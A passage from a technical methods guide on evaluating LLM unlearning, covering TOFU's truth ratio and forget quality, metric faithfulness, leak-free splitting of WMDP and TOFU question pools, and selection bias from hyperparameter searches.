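Maini and colleagues paraphrased the answer because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data. They wanted to detect models that no longer reproduce the original sentence but still assign a higher probability to the correct answer than to incorrect ones. The question, however, is word for word the one used in both fine-tuning and unlearning.

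The term "truth ratio" now refers to more than one formula. Dorna and colleagues divide the probability of the right answer by the sum of the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, which gives 0.86 for the model that knows about the beekeeper and 0.50 for the one that doesn't. A high value in this version indicates knowledge, the reverse of the original. *UnlearningSoup* (2026), for example, uses this version, so a reviewer should check the formula before comparing truth ratios across papers.

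### Forget quality

Individual truth ratios need a baseline to show whether unlearning succeeded. Maini and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a second model from the same base on the retain set alone. This model was never trained on data about the forgotten authors, so an unlearned model should behave like it.

Both models answer the forget questions, which gives two lists of truth ratios. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the two distributions. Let $F_U(x)$ be the share of the unlearned model's ratios that are at or below $x$, and $F_R(x)$ the same share for the retrained model. The test uses the largest gap between them:

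$$D = \sup_x |F_U(x) - F_R(x)|$$

Forget quality is the p-value of this test, roughly the chance of a gap at least this large if both lists came from the same distribution. With $n$ questions per model, Maini and colleagues' formula reduces to $p = 2e^{-nD^2}$ (capped at 1). A p-value near 1 means the test found no difference, which counts as good forgetting.

The number of questions has a large effect. The last column below is converted from the Llama-3.2-1B results in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026). The other two columns are calculated from the formula.

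| Forget questions | Gap at which p = 0.05 | Forget quality when the gap is 0.20 | Forget quality before any unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (1% task) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.001 |
| 200 (5% task) | 0.14 | 0.0007 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 400 (10% task) | 0.10 | 0.0000002 | 2 × 10⁻²¹ |

A pass on TOFU's 1% task is weak evidence of unlearning. The same gap of 0.20 passes comfortably on the 1% task and fails badly on the 10% task. Koh and colleagues follow the usual practice of treating a model as indistinguishable from the retrained model if its forget quality is above 0.05. Their Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.014 on the 1% task before any unlearning, so it needed only a small change to pass. They also report the same forget quality for four methods on the 1B model, which is possible because a gap between two lists of 40 can take only a few dozen values.

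*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) notes that p-values can't be directly compared as measures of how strongly a model has forgotten, and reports other measures in its main text. Some papers give the logarithm of the p-value, where closer to zero is better, and some reverse the logarithm's sign.

Maini and colleagues checked the test on models whose training history they knew. When they compared retrained models with each other on forget questions, the p-values ranged from 0.77 to 0.99. A model trained on all of TOFU, with no unlearning, scored about 10⁻¹⁹ on the 10% task. Both results are as expected. But the original Llama-2-7B, which had no TOFU training, scored only 0.003 on that task and 0.03 on the 5% task. It can't contain any knowledge of TOFU's fictional authors, so a low forget quality doesn't prove that knowledge remains. It shows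 only that two models differ, which can happen because one of them never learned TOFU's style of answer.

Maini and colleagues warn that a model reduced to gibberish can also score high on forget quality, because it may assign equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers and so match the retrained model's ratios. They therefore pair forget quality with model utility, which is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, from three measures on each of three sets of questions (the retain set, real authors and world facts). One very low number pulls the whole score down.

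The retain questions in that score also overlap with the training data. The model trained on them during fine-tuning, and methods such as gradient difference train it on some of them again during unlearning. Only the 100 questions about real authors and the 117 about world facts come from outside the fine-tuning data. If a method does well on the retain questions but badly on those two sets, it has preserved the answers used in training but not the model's other knowledge.

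### The defence for deletion requests

A deletion request is a request to remove the forget corpus itself, so the obvious first check is whether the model still produces it. Dorna and colleagues defend tuning on the forget set for this reason, and the argument is even stronger for a final check. Unlike WMDP, TOFU also has a retrained model that shows how much a model should get right by guessing.

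Maini and colleagues add that unlearning, unlike most machine learning, requires overfitting. The aim is to change a model's answers about one author without changing anything else. A method that generalised too well would damage the model's answers about other writers, and the researchers found that making a model unlearn invented biographies could cause it to answer questions about Barack Obama incorrectly.

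TOFU aims to make a model forget everything about a person, not just the answers to a list of questions. It warns that a method may "only locally modify the model outputs around a particular query". Thaker and colleagues complain that most papers using the benchmark cite it uncritically despite such caveats.

The invented author shows how this could happen. The table gives possible truth ratios after unlearning.

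| Question about Ilse Varga | Retrained model | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| What does Ilse Varga's father do for a living? (training question) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Which trade did Ilse Varga's father practise? | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Did Ilse Varga grow up around beehives or ovens? | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Only the first row counts towards forget quality. If every forget question behaved like this one, the two distributions would be identical and forget quality would be 1, but anyone could still get the answers by rewording the questions. Some later studies, including *SAUL* (2026), therefore also test reworded questions.

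Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Confess What You Know* that forgetting can be largely limited to the questions used for unlearning. For each of 20 TOFU authors, they taught a model ten question-answer pairs and then ran gradient ascent on five of those pairs. The table shows the average probability the model gave to the learned answers.

| Questions | Before | After 60 steps |
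|---|---|---|
| Five per author, in the forget corpus | 0.995 | 0.312 |
| Five others about the same authors | 0.996 | 0.624 |
| Questions about other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 |

The model's answers to the five omitted questions got only slightly worse than its answers about unrelated authors did. Almost all of that decline came from general damage to the model, so the method had removed the listed answers but not the rest of what the model knew about the authors. A test that used only questions from the forget corpus would not have shown this.

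This experiment doesn't show that an ordinary TOFU result is false. Kim and colleagues tested facts left out of the forget corpus, not rewordings of facts in it, and the standard setup leaves none out because it includes all 20 question-answer pairs about each person to be forgotten. They also used plain gradient ascent, one of the crudest unlearning methods. The experiment matters most for real deletion requests, because people who ask for deletion rarely know everything the model has learned about them.

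Testing on the forget corpus is appropriate for a deletion request. A model that still reproduces the record has failed, but passing the test meets only the first requirement.

### How the reference answer changes the verdict

TOFU's score depends on the wording of the answer as well as the question. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU, used five methods to unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, and compared the results with retrained models. They also computed forget quality for gradient ascent once with the usual paraphrased answers and once with the original answers from the training data.

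On the 1% task, the logarithm of forget quality was −20.73 before unlearning. After unlearning, it appeared to improve to −5.03 with the paraphrases but worsened to −31.05 with the original answers. The sample outputs support the second result. When asked about one author's parents, the unlearned model still repeated the stored sentence word for word, saying that the father was a florist and the mother a game developer.

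The paraphrase was meant to make the test stricter by catching knowledge that survives after the exact sentence is gone. Here, though, the model kept the exact sentence while its ratios on the paraphrases moved towards those of the retrained model. A study of private data should therefore report results for both the exact wording and the paraphrases, since a model that reproduces a record verbatim has not deleted it.

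Cho and colleagues describe these numbers as base-10 logarithms, which is odd because, with 40 questions per model, the test can't return a p-value below about 10⁻²³, even if the two lists don't overlap at all. They may be natural logarithms, in which case −5.03 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.007. Either way, the model fails at the usual cut-off of 0.05, so a strict reader would not have called it a success. It would be a mistake to treat a higher p-value as partial forgetting.

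Cho and colleagues propose a measure that needs no reference answer. FADE (functional alignment for distributional equivalence) samples 100 answers per question from each model and measures how much less likely the other model finds them:

$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_R}\!\left[\log\frac{p_R(x\mid q)}{p_U(x\mid q)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_U}\!\left[\log\frac{p_U(x\mid q)}{p_R(x\mid q)}\right]$$

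$p_R$ and $p_U$ are the probabilities under the retrained and unlearned models. A distance of zero means the two models behave identically. Retrained models differ slightly because of random choices in training, so Cho and colleagues trained several with different random seeds and used the distance between them as a realistic target.

No method came near that target. Gradient ascent and gradient difference moved further from the retrained model as unlearning went on, while NPO levelled off well short of it. Inverted hinge loss scored almost perfectly on forget quality in the 10% task and kept good utility, but also missed the FADE target.

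For example, when asked what an invented author's father did for a living, the retrained models made plausible guesses, such as videographer or dermatologist, and largely agreed on which were likely. The unlearned models gave these guesses very low probability. They repeated a single word, produced unrelated text or declined to answer, whereas a model that simply didn't know the answer would guess as the retrained models did.

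FADE is a strict standard and not always the right one, because it penalises a model for saying "I don't know", which might satisfy the person who requested the deletion. It also uses the original forget questions for both models, so it removes the dependence on a reference answer but not the overlap between the forget set and the evaluation questions.

### Whether the metrics detect knowledge

Dorna and colleagues trained 60 versions of Llama-3.2-1B to test the metrics. They trained half on the facts about the 20 authors in the 10% task, using the original question-answer pairs, reworded answers or biographies. They kept these facts out of the other half's training data, although some of those models trained on the same questions with wrong answers, or on biographies of real celebrities. A faithful metric should give the first half higher scores. The researchers measured this with AUC, the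 probability that a randomly chosen model from the first half outscores one from the second, where 0.5 is chance.

They then took about 400 unlearned models, discarded those that had lost too much utility or had not forgotten according to the metric being tested, and compared relearning in the rest. A metric does well if its score rises no faster during relearning for the unlearned models than for a retrained one. The last column below gives the result, where 1 is best.

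| Metric | Faithfulness (AUC) | Robustness to relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Probability of the original answer | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |

Extraction strength is based on how much of an answer a model needs as a prompt before it can complete the rest exactly. It performed best overall once the researchers also tested whether scores hold up when the model is compressed to 4-bit numbers. In their conference slides, the researchers still conclude that "no metric is truly faithful or robust".

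The truth ratio was the best of the 12 metrics at distinguishing models that had learned the facts from models that hadn't, but among the worst at detecting knowledge that unlearning had only suppressed. Detecting suppressed knowledge matters more in an unlearning study. The 0.95 figure doesn't apply directly to a standard TOFU score, because Dorna and colleagues used reworded questions and their own version of the ratio. Forget quality was not among the 12 metrics.

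Koh and colleagues found a similar weakness in forget quality. They looked at the words that carry the answer, such as the genre in a sentence about what an author wrote. Before unlearning on the 1% task, their 1B model gave these words an average probability of 0.95, while the retrained model gave them 0.40. After unlearning with TNPO, a variant of NPO that weights words differently, the average was 0.97. Yet they report a forget quality of about 0.77 for TNPO on that task, which passes easily. If both results come from the same run, the model passed even though unlearning had not lowered the probability of the answer words.

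The 0.40 is also a reason not to treat lower scores as better. A model that has never encountered an author can often guess the answer, so if a model gives the right words a probability near zero, the unlearning has gone too far. Dorna and colleagues ranked eight methods, and gradient difference came first when they combined only forgetting and general ability. It scored 0.97 for forgetting, while the retrained model scored 0.31. It came last when they added a privacy score based on closeness to the retrained model.

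That privacy score depends on data that the original TOFU lacks. It uses membership inference, a method of inferring from a model's confidence whether a text was in its training data. This requires comparable texts that the model wasn't trained on, so Dorna and colleagues generated more invented authors with the same version of GPT-4 and the same prompts. These holdout splits are useful for privacy tests, but the name "holdout" can be misleading because they contain no new questions about the forgotten authors. They therefore can't show whether forgetting extends beyond the training questions.

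### Claims a TOFU score can carry

| Claim in the paper | Support from a standard TOFU score |
|---|---|
| The model no longer recites the deleted records | Good, if the study scores the original answers and shows the retrained model's results alongside |
| On these questions, the model weighs right and wrong answers much as a retrained model would | Fair on the 5% and 10% tasks if utility holds up, weak on the 1% task |
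| One method forgets more than another | Poor from forget quality, better from each method's distance to the retrained model on several metrics |
| The model has forgotten the authors, however anyone asks | None, because every test question was in the forget corpus |
| The knowledge is no longer in the weights | None without an attack |
| The method would remove facts learned in pretraining | None, because the model learned every TOFU fact in a short fine-tuning run |

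A reviewer can ask for two quick additions. The first is the gap $D$, printed beside forget quality with the number of questions, so that readers can compare the three tasks. The second is another retrained model with a different random seed, scored as if it were an unlearned model, to show how close to the target any method could realistically get. Dorna and colleagues put the turnaround time for experiments on their 1B model at 15 minutes, so time is rarely a good reason to refuse.

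## Splitting questions so that the pools share no facts

A study that keeps unlearning, tuning, attack and final test apart needs a separate pool of questions for each stage. Assigning questions to pools at random puts questions about the same fact in different pools, so a pool used early in the study contains answers to questions in a later one.

### How a random split leaks

A TOFU-style dataset might contain these six questions about Ilse Varga, the invented author with the beekeeping father.

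| | Question | Fact it asks for | Fact it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What does Ilse Varga's father do for a living? | Father's job | – |
| 2 | Did Ilse Varga grow up around beehives or ovens? | Father's job | – |
| 3 | What is Ilse Varga's birthplace? | Birthplace | – |
| 4 | What genre does the Szeged-born writer Ilse Varga prefer? | Genre | Birthplace |
| 5 | Which award did Ilse Varga win for her crime novels? | Award | Genre |
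| 6 | What is Ilse Varga's year of birth? | Birth year | – |

Questions 1 and 2 ask for the same fact in different words. Question 4 contains the answer to question 3, and question 5 contains the answer to question 4. If a researcher randomly splits a large set of questions into $m$ equal pools, $k$ linked questions all land in the same pool with probability of about $m^{1-k}$. With four pools, this probability is about 1/4 for questions 1 and 2 and about 1/16 for questions 3 to 5.

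TOFU questions about the same author often share facts because of how Maini and colleagues generated them. All 20 questions about an author come from the same few attributes, and each answer had to be self-contained, so the answers often repeat one another's facts. One question about the invented writer Jaime Vasquez mentions true crime, and another asks what type of books Vasquez writes. Maini and colleagues also prompted GPT-4 to choose each name to suit the author's birthplace, gender and year of birth, so the name can hint at those facts.

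Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop a released model from learning forbidden facts. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, they divided TOFU by question, giving ten of each author's questions to the defender and the other ten to the attacker. They acknowledge that this separates the records but does not establish that the two halves share no facts.

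WMDP has the same problem. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, print some of its closest pairs of cybersecurity questions. One question about a program in the 2014 Jeep Cherokee appears twice. Another pair asks what "grunts" are in Covenant, a hacking framework, with the words in a different order. In a third pair, about a similar tool called Empire, one question asks for the first step in setting up a Dropbox connection, and the other nearly gives the answer by asking what to do after setting up the Dropbox developer account. If a researcher trains on a random four fifths of the questions, a test question from such a pair has an 80% chance of having its match in the training data.

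### The procedure

1. **Define the fact.** For each question, write down the fact it asks for as a subject, a relation and a value, such as (Ilse Varga, father's job, beekeeper). Note any other facts that the question or its answer gives away. If a question has no such fact because it asks the model to work something out, set it aside.

2. **Group the questions.** Link two questions if someone who knew neither answer would do better on one after learning the other. Deeb and Roger's standard is that nobody could realistically guess any one of the facts from all the others and the rest of the training data. Links chain together, so questions 3, 4 and 5 in the table form one group even though 3 and 5 have nothing in common.

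3. **Assign whole groups to pools.** Do this at random within each subject, so that one pool doesn't get most of the biology. Place the largest groups first, since a large group left until last may not fit anywhere. Save the assignment before training anything.

4. **Remove near-duplicates.** Search for similar questions in different pools, because the grouping will have missed some. Move one of the pair or delete it. Two similar questions in the same pool leak nothing.

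5. **Check by hand.** Read the most similar pairs that remain across pools. Then read some pairs that mention the same person, program or organism but have low similarity scores, since a similarity search can miss two questions that approach one fact from different directions.

6. **Count what is left.** Count groups as well as questions. If a test pool has 300 questions about 75 facts and the model either knows a fact or doesn't, the pool is only as precise as one with 75 questions.

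For TOFU, the second step usually groups all 20 questions about an author, so in practice the questions are split by author. A team working on the 10% task could use five of the 20 forgotten authors for tuning, five for the attack and ten for the final test. The team would still have to unlearn all 20, because a deletion request applies to particular people. Some information would leak even between these pools, because TOFU authors share answer patterns, as Feng and colleagues found.

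### How Deeb and Roger filtered WMDP

Deeb and Roger needed disjoint pools for an attack that retrains an unlearned model on some forgotten facts and tests it on others. They started with WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions and left out chemistry.

They first removed template questions by searching for phrases such as "What is the output". Many of these show a piece of code and ask which arguments make it return a particular number. Two such questions may contain entirely different code, but a model trained on one gets better at the other.

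They then looked for duplicates among the rest. Comparing every pair by hand was impossible, since 3,260 questions make 5.3 million pairs. They used an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness for two such lists $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

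The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Deeb and Roger compared questions with questions and answers with answers. They set the cut-off at 0.7 for cybersecurity and at a stricter 0.6 for biology. They also read pairs just below the cut-offs, and these did not seem to be about the same facts.

The filter left 785 questions, 24% of the original set. Deeb and Roger call it very aggressive and say that most of the questions it removed were false positives. An embedding model gives high similarity scores to questions on the same subject even when their answers are unrelated, and WMDP covers only a few subjects.

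The filter still leaves some related questions. In one of the closest remaining pairs, one question is about hiding code from a decompiler, a program that turns machine code into readable code, and the other is about tricking a decompiler into showing a misleading function call. The answers differ, but having just learned about one would make the other easier for a model.

Deleting questions to separate facts is wasteful because, if "most" means at least half, the filter removed more than 1,200 usable questions. A researcher could instead use similarity only to find candidate pairs, confirm which pairs share a fact, and keep those related questions in the same pool. WMDP would then provide more than 2,000 questions for the study. A language model could read the candidate pairs first, and a person could check a sample. Without that step, a similarity cut-off of 0.6 would probably link much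 of WMDP-Bio into one very large group.

### Events, subjects and birthdays

Deeb and Roger wanted datasets of facts that share little information with each other, that models know well before unlearning, and that resemble what people want to remove. No dataset they used meets all three conditions, so they used four.

| Dataset | What keeps the facts apart | Known from pretraining | Main weakness |
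|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Each question asks for the date of a different 20th-century event | Yes | Related events help date one another |
| MMLU | Attack and test questions come from different subjects | Yes | Retraining on one subject may not reach knowledge hidden in another |
| WMDP-Deduped | Keyword and similarity filters | Yes | Related topics remain |
| Random Birthdays | Names and birth years are random | No, fine-tuning adds them | Fine-tuned facts may be easier to remove |

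The Years questions are easy to write and check, but the facts they test are less independent than they look. A typical question is when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain, with the options 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978. Anyone who knew that he succeeded Franco could infer the answer from a question about Franco's death, which was also in 1975. A researcher who builds a similar set should group events by country and period, or by the people involved.

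For MMLU, Deeb and Roger sorted the subjects into ten categories, using four for the attack, one for the test and five as the retain set. This is the simplest of their solutions to copy, since it works with any exam that has labelled subjects. Splitting by subject makes the attack weaker, because unlearning might hide a model's knowledge of law and of physics in different ways. If retraining on other subjects brings the law answers back, the knowledge was there, but if it doesn't, those subjects may have been too different from law.

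The invented birthdays come closest to independence, because knowing that one made-up person was born in 1965 reveals nothing about anyone else. But no model knows these facts beforehand, so the researchers had to teach them by fine-tuning, as TOFU does.

### The repeated names

An early version of Deeb and Roger's birthday dataset mistakenly listed a few names more than once, with different birthdays. After unlearning, retraining on some of the birthdays appeared to recover the others, as it had with the other three datasets, so unlearning seemed only to have hidden the information.

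An ICLR reviewer asked about duplicate names. Deeb and Roger found the repeats, replaced them with unique name-birthday pairs and reran the experiments. This time, retraining could not recover most of the information after unlearning with gradient difference or by training on random incorrect answers. They do not report this for RMU, the third unlearning method. The results for the other datasets did not change.

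It is unclear how a few repeated names had such a large effect. Each repeat came with a different date, so retraining on one copy taught the model the wrong answer to the other, which should have lowered accuracy on the test pool if it had any effect. The contradictory pairs may have changed how the model learned or unlearned birthdays in general, but Deeb and Roger offer no explanation. The mistake was easy to catch, since counting distinct names takes one line of code. The same check works on any dataset whose facts are written as in the first step of the procedure. No subject and relation should appear with two values unless both are true.

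The correction also changed what the experiment seems to show about TOFU. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger (2024) concluded that tests on synthetic facts added by fine-tuning may overestimate how well unlearning works. He noted that the result held over several runs but came from only one dataset. Because of this concern, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) avoided TOFU and started from WMDP-Deduped in *RepSelect*, a paper on an unlearning method meant to withstand relearning.

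### How precise the pools can be

Each of Deeb and Roger's datasets has five pools of 157 questions. A run of their attack trains on four pools and tests on the fifth. If a model's accuracy on $n$ independent questions is $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is largest when $p$ is 0.5. They did two runs with different test pools, 314 questions in all, so the 95% margin of error is at most

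$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{4\times 314}} \approx 0.055$$

or 5.5 points either way. (The last line of the calculation in their paper omits the 1.96, but the result includes it.) One pool alone would give 7.8 points, and testing on all five in turn would give 3.5. These margins cover only the luck of which questions are in the pool. Retraining with a different random seed adds variation of its own.

Further filtering makes the pools even smaller. Sondej and colleagues kept only the WMDP-Deduped questions with answers under 60 characters, and dropped those answered by "all of the above" or "none of the above". This left 189 biology and 298 cybersecurity questions, and they split each set in half between attack and test. The test pools have 95 and 149 questions, which would give margins of up to 10 and 8 points for accuracy. Sondej and colleagues instead report the probability a model gives to the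 correct answer. This score usually varies less from question to question, and because it lies between 0 and 1, its margins can't exceed those upper limits.

The best way to divide 785 questions depends on what the unlearning method trains on. The table shows one proposed allocation for a forget corpus made from questions and another for one made of documents, such as WMDP's scientific papers. The standard errors are the largest possible values, in percentage points.

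| Pool | Corpus made from questions | Standard error | Corpus made of documents | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | 200 | Not scored | 0 | – |
| Tuning | 135 | 4.3 | 185 | 3.7 |
| Attack | 150 | Not scored | 200 | Not scored |
| Final test | 300 | 2.9 | 400 | 2.5 |

The final test gets the most questions because it produces the published number. Tuning needs fewer, since 135 questions are easily enough to distinguish a setting that leaves accuracy at 60% from one that lowers it to 30%, and a two-point difference is too small to base a choice on. The size of the attack pool is harder to justify. Łucki and colleagues undid most of the unlearning in their experiment with ten or fewer unrelated samples, but Deeb and Roger trained on 628 questions. If an attack with 150 questions fails, the researchers should repeat it with more before concluding that the knowledge is gone.

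Keeping the unlearning pool separate suits a claim that a whole subject is gone, because the final test then covers facts that the method never trained on. A method that removes only the facts in its forget corpus will correctly fail this test. If the claim is only that certain listed facts are gone, the forget corpus has to cover the facts in every pool, so the second allocation applies. Deeb and Roger used this allocation, turning all the questions into plain sentences for the unlearning and keeping only the attack and test questions separate from each other.

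Comparisons between two methods can be more precise than these figures suggest, provided that both models answer the same questions. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the first model gets right, and $c$ the number that only the second gets right. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose exactly one of two models is right on 60 of 300 questions, the first on 35 and the second on 25. The difference in their scores is 3.3 points with a standard error of 2.6, so it could easily be chance. If the scores were treated as coming from separate sets of questions, the standard error would be about 3.7 for models near 30% accuracy. WMDP-Deduped cannot reliably detect differences much smaller than this. Even a single model's score would need about 2,400 questions for a margin of error of two points.

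### Skills and inferable facts

The procedure assumes that each question tests a fact that can be separated from the others, which isn't true of skills. Deeb and Roger give the example of coding, where it is hard to divide questions into two sets so that training on one doesn't help with the other. If accuracy rises after retraining, the model may have recovered a hidden skill or learned it again, and the score would be the same either way.

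Roger is more optimistic about a partial solution. Writing Python requires knowing its syntax, which consists of facts that a developer could try to remove. A researcher could split questions about syntax into pools in the usual way. The result would apply only to knowledge of syntax, though, and a model that had lost some of it might still write working code.

Facts that follow from one another cause a different problem, because the pools can share information even when a check of every pair of questions finds no overlap. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from an invented family. Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross, and Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross. Together, these facts imply that Wyatt is Camila's child, at least under the paper's simple family rules. Neither fact implies it alone, so a search for similar pairs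 would not flag a split that puts the first two facts in the attack pool and the third in the final test.

Wu and colleagues write $\Omega(K, R)$ for everything that follows from a set of facts $K$ under a set of rules $R$. In this notation, if $K$ is what the model is meant to keep, $T$ the attack facts and $V$ the test facts, the pools are safe only if

$$V \cap \Omega(K \cup T,\, R) = \varnothing$$

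Retained knowledge matters as much as the attack pool. If the retain set includes Camila's marriage, one fact in the attack pool is enough to reveal her child.

Their dataset has 400 family relationships among 100 invented people over four generations, and 48 rules that connect them. Grouping every fact with the facts that help imply it would probably put most of the family in one group, leaving little to split. To build pools with no such links between them, a researcher would need many small, unrelated families and should assign each family whole to one pool.

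Explicit rules work for families because the deductions are certain, but most real links are only probable. For example, a name suggests a birthplace, and a book title suggests a genre. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) argues that fixed rules often miss such dependencies. It instead asks the unlearned model for related facts, and a second language model uses them to try to infer the fact that should have been forgotten. The same method could screen pools before a study begins. Researchers could give a capable model the attack facts and the retained facts, ask it the test questions, and move or delete any questions it answers much better with those facts than without them. Invented facts suit this screening best, because a capable model may already know real ones.

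## Choosing settings without looking at the test questions

Separate pools protect a study only if the researchers also keep the final test questions out of tuning. If they choose the learning rate, loss weights, layer to change or stopping point using the score the paper later reports, the test questions have influenced the model even though it never trained on them.

Researchers can easily forget that the stopping point is also a setting. A researcher who tries four learning rates and saves the model after each of eight passes over the data has 32 models to choose from.

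### How published studies chose

For the paper that introduced WMDP, Li and colleagues compared RMU with three older methods and ran large searches over settings. They tried 36 combinations for LLMU, a variant of gradient ascent, by crossing four learning rates, three training lengths and three weights on the forget loss. They also tried 36 for SSD, which weakens the parameters that matter more for the forget corpus than for the retain set. They tried at least 18 for SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to differ from the original's outputs on the forget corpus and match them elsewhere.

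RMU was probably tuned more than any of these. The search covered every layer from the third to the last and three training lengths. If the researchers tried every layer with every training length, that makes 90 combinations for Zephyr-7B, which has 32 layers. This doesn't count the weight on the retain loss, which they also tuned. In describing the search, they don't say which questions they used for tuning or how they chose the final settings, but they plot the results as WMDP accuracy against MMLU accuracy.

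In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearning still works if the forget corpus has gaps, paraphrases or watermarks. For NPO on WMDP, they searched over the learning rate and the retain weight and kept the model whose performance stayed closest to that of the original Zephyr-7B, regardless of its forgetting score. For RMU, the other method, they give search ranges but no rule for choosing among the results.

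*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the most explicit about how settings were chosen. It introduces GEMMU, a benchmark for models that read images as well as text, and chooses all settings by scores on the training examples. The table compares these searches with two other recent ones.

| Study | Settings tried | What decided between them | Separate tuning questions |
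|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 18 or more per method | Not stated | None named |
| Wang and colleagues, NPO | Grid over learning rate and retain weight | Closeness to the original model's performance | None named |
| Wang and colleagues, RMU | Grid over learning rate and retain weight | Not stated | None named |
| *UnlearningSoup* | 7 runs per method on TOFU, 6 on WMDP | The benchmarks' own scores | None named |
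| *Forget What Comes Next* | About 2,400 across all methods and benchmarks | Nothing, since it plots the best trade-offs | None named |
| Chew and colleagues | 4 to 6 per method, most with 8 stopping points | Scores on the training examples | None, for lack of images |

None of these studies reports a pool of questions used only for tuning. Of those in the earlier sections, *Learning What to Forget* comes closest. It tuned on a different score from the one it reported, but both scores covered the same facts. EvoMU separated tuning from testing the least, since it used the WMDP-Bio questions both to train its models and to rank its candidate losses.

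### What picking the best of twenty does to a score

Suppose a researcher tries $k$ configurations and all of them leave the model with the same true accuracy $p$, meaning its accuracy over an endless supply of similar questions. On a test of $n$ questions, each measured accuracy $\hat p_i$ misses $p$ by chance, with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The researcher reports the lowest one. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, its expected value is

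$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_i \hat p_i\big] \approx p - m_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $m_k$ is the average size of the largest of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.16 for 5 draws, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. The table shows how many percentage points too low the reported score would be when the true accuracy is 30%.

| Test questions | Standard error | Best of 5 | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
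|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,987 (WMDP-Cyber) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 1,273 (WMDP-Bio) | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 157 (one pool of WMDP-Deduped) | 3.7 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 9.2 |
| 40 (the size of TOFU's 1% task) | 7.2 | 8.4 | 13.5 | 18.2 |

The last row assumes that each answer counts as simply right or wrong. TOFU's usual scores are graded, so they tend to vary less.

The hypothetical team from the first section reported 26% as the best of 20 runs. By this calculation, its model's true accuracy could be about 28%. The two-point difference hardly affects whether unlearning worked, because the model started at 64%. But it could account for a claimed two-point lead over a rival method, especially if the team ran the rival only once with the published settings.

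Li and colleagues may have tried 90 settings for RMU and as few as 18 for SCRUB in their comparison. On WMDP-Bio, the luck of picking the best result from more settings would give RMU an advantage of less than one point. RMU beat SCRUB by 12.6 points, so that luck alone can't explain its lead.

**Shared questions shrink the bias.** All the configurations answer the same test, so an unusually hard question lowers every score together and gives no configuration an advantage. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two configurations, the bias becomes

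$$m_k\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the 2.4 points on WMDP-Bio fall to 1.7, and with $\rho = 0.9$ to 0.8. Results from Wang and colleagues give an idea of a realistic $\rho$. They compared the WMDP questions that RMU models got wrong after unlearning on clean text with those they got wrong after unlearning on altered text. More than 93% of the questions wrong in either case were wrong in both. With accuracies near 32%, that overlap implies a correlation of about 0.9.

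Those models differed mainly in their training text. Models that differ in learning rate or layer probably make less similar mistakes, so 0.9 is likely too high for an ordinary search. A team that saves every model's answer to every question can calculate its own correlation in a few lines of code.

**Real differences between configurations shrink it too.** If one setting truly forgets more than the others, it will usually win on merit. Let $\sigma$ be the standard error and $\tau$ the spread (standard deviation) of the configurations' true accuracies. For normal distributions and independent errors, the bias is

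$$m_k\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}$$

When the true spread is three times the standard error, less than a third of the original bias remains. The bias is therefore worst at the end of a long search, when a team is choosing among settings that work about equally well.

These formulas assume that the configurations were chosen in advance, so they omit the bias that comes from fitting the settings to the test. In practice, researchers look at the first results and try more settings near the best ones, so each round builds on chance errors that made earlier settings look good. Li and colleagues, for example, chose their search ranges for SSD after trying values by hand, so the paper doesn't show how many settings they tried.

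A search can also find settings that suit the test's format. Suppose that changing one layer stops a model from matching answers to the letters A to D. That setting will lower accuracy on WMDP-Bio, and would lower it just as much on a thousand new questions in the same format. A larger test wouldn't correct the low score, because it isn't due to chance.

The correlation and the true spread are usually unknown, so subtracting the figures in the table is not a reliable way to correct a published score. Scoring the winning setting once on new questions is simpler. Chance errors in the search then don't affect the result, and only the ordinary standard error remains.

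### Why shared settings are no escape

Giving every method the same settings, without tuning, fails as a way to avoid the problem, and Chew and colleagues show why. They compared RMU with KL Min, a form of gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model on retain data. They ran both methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, and scored each as accuracy on what the model should keep minus accuracy on what it should forget.

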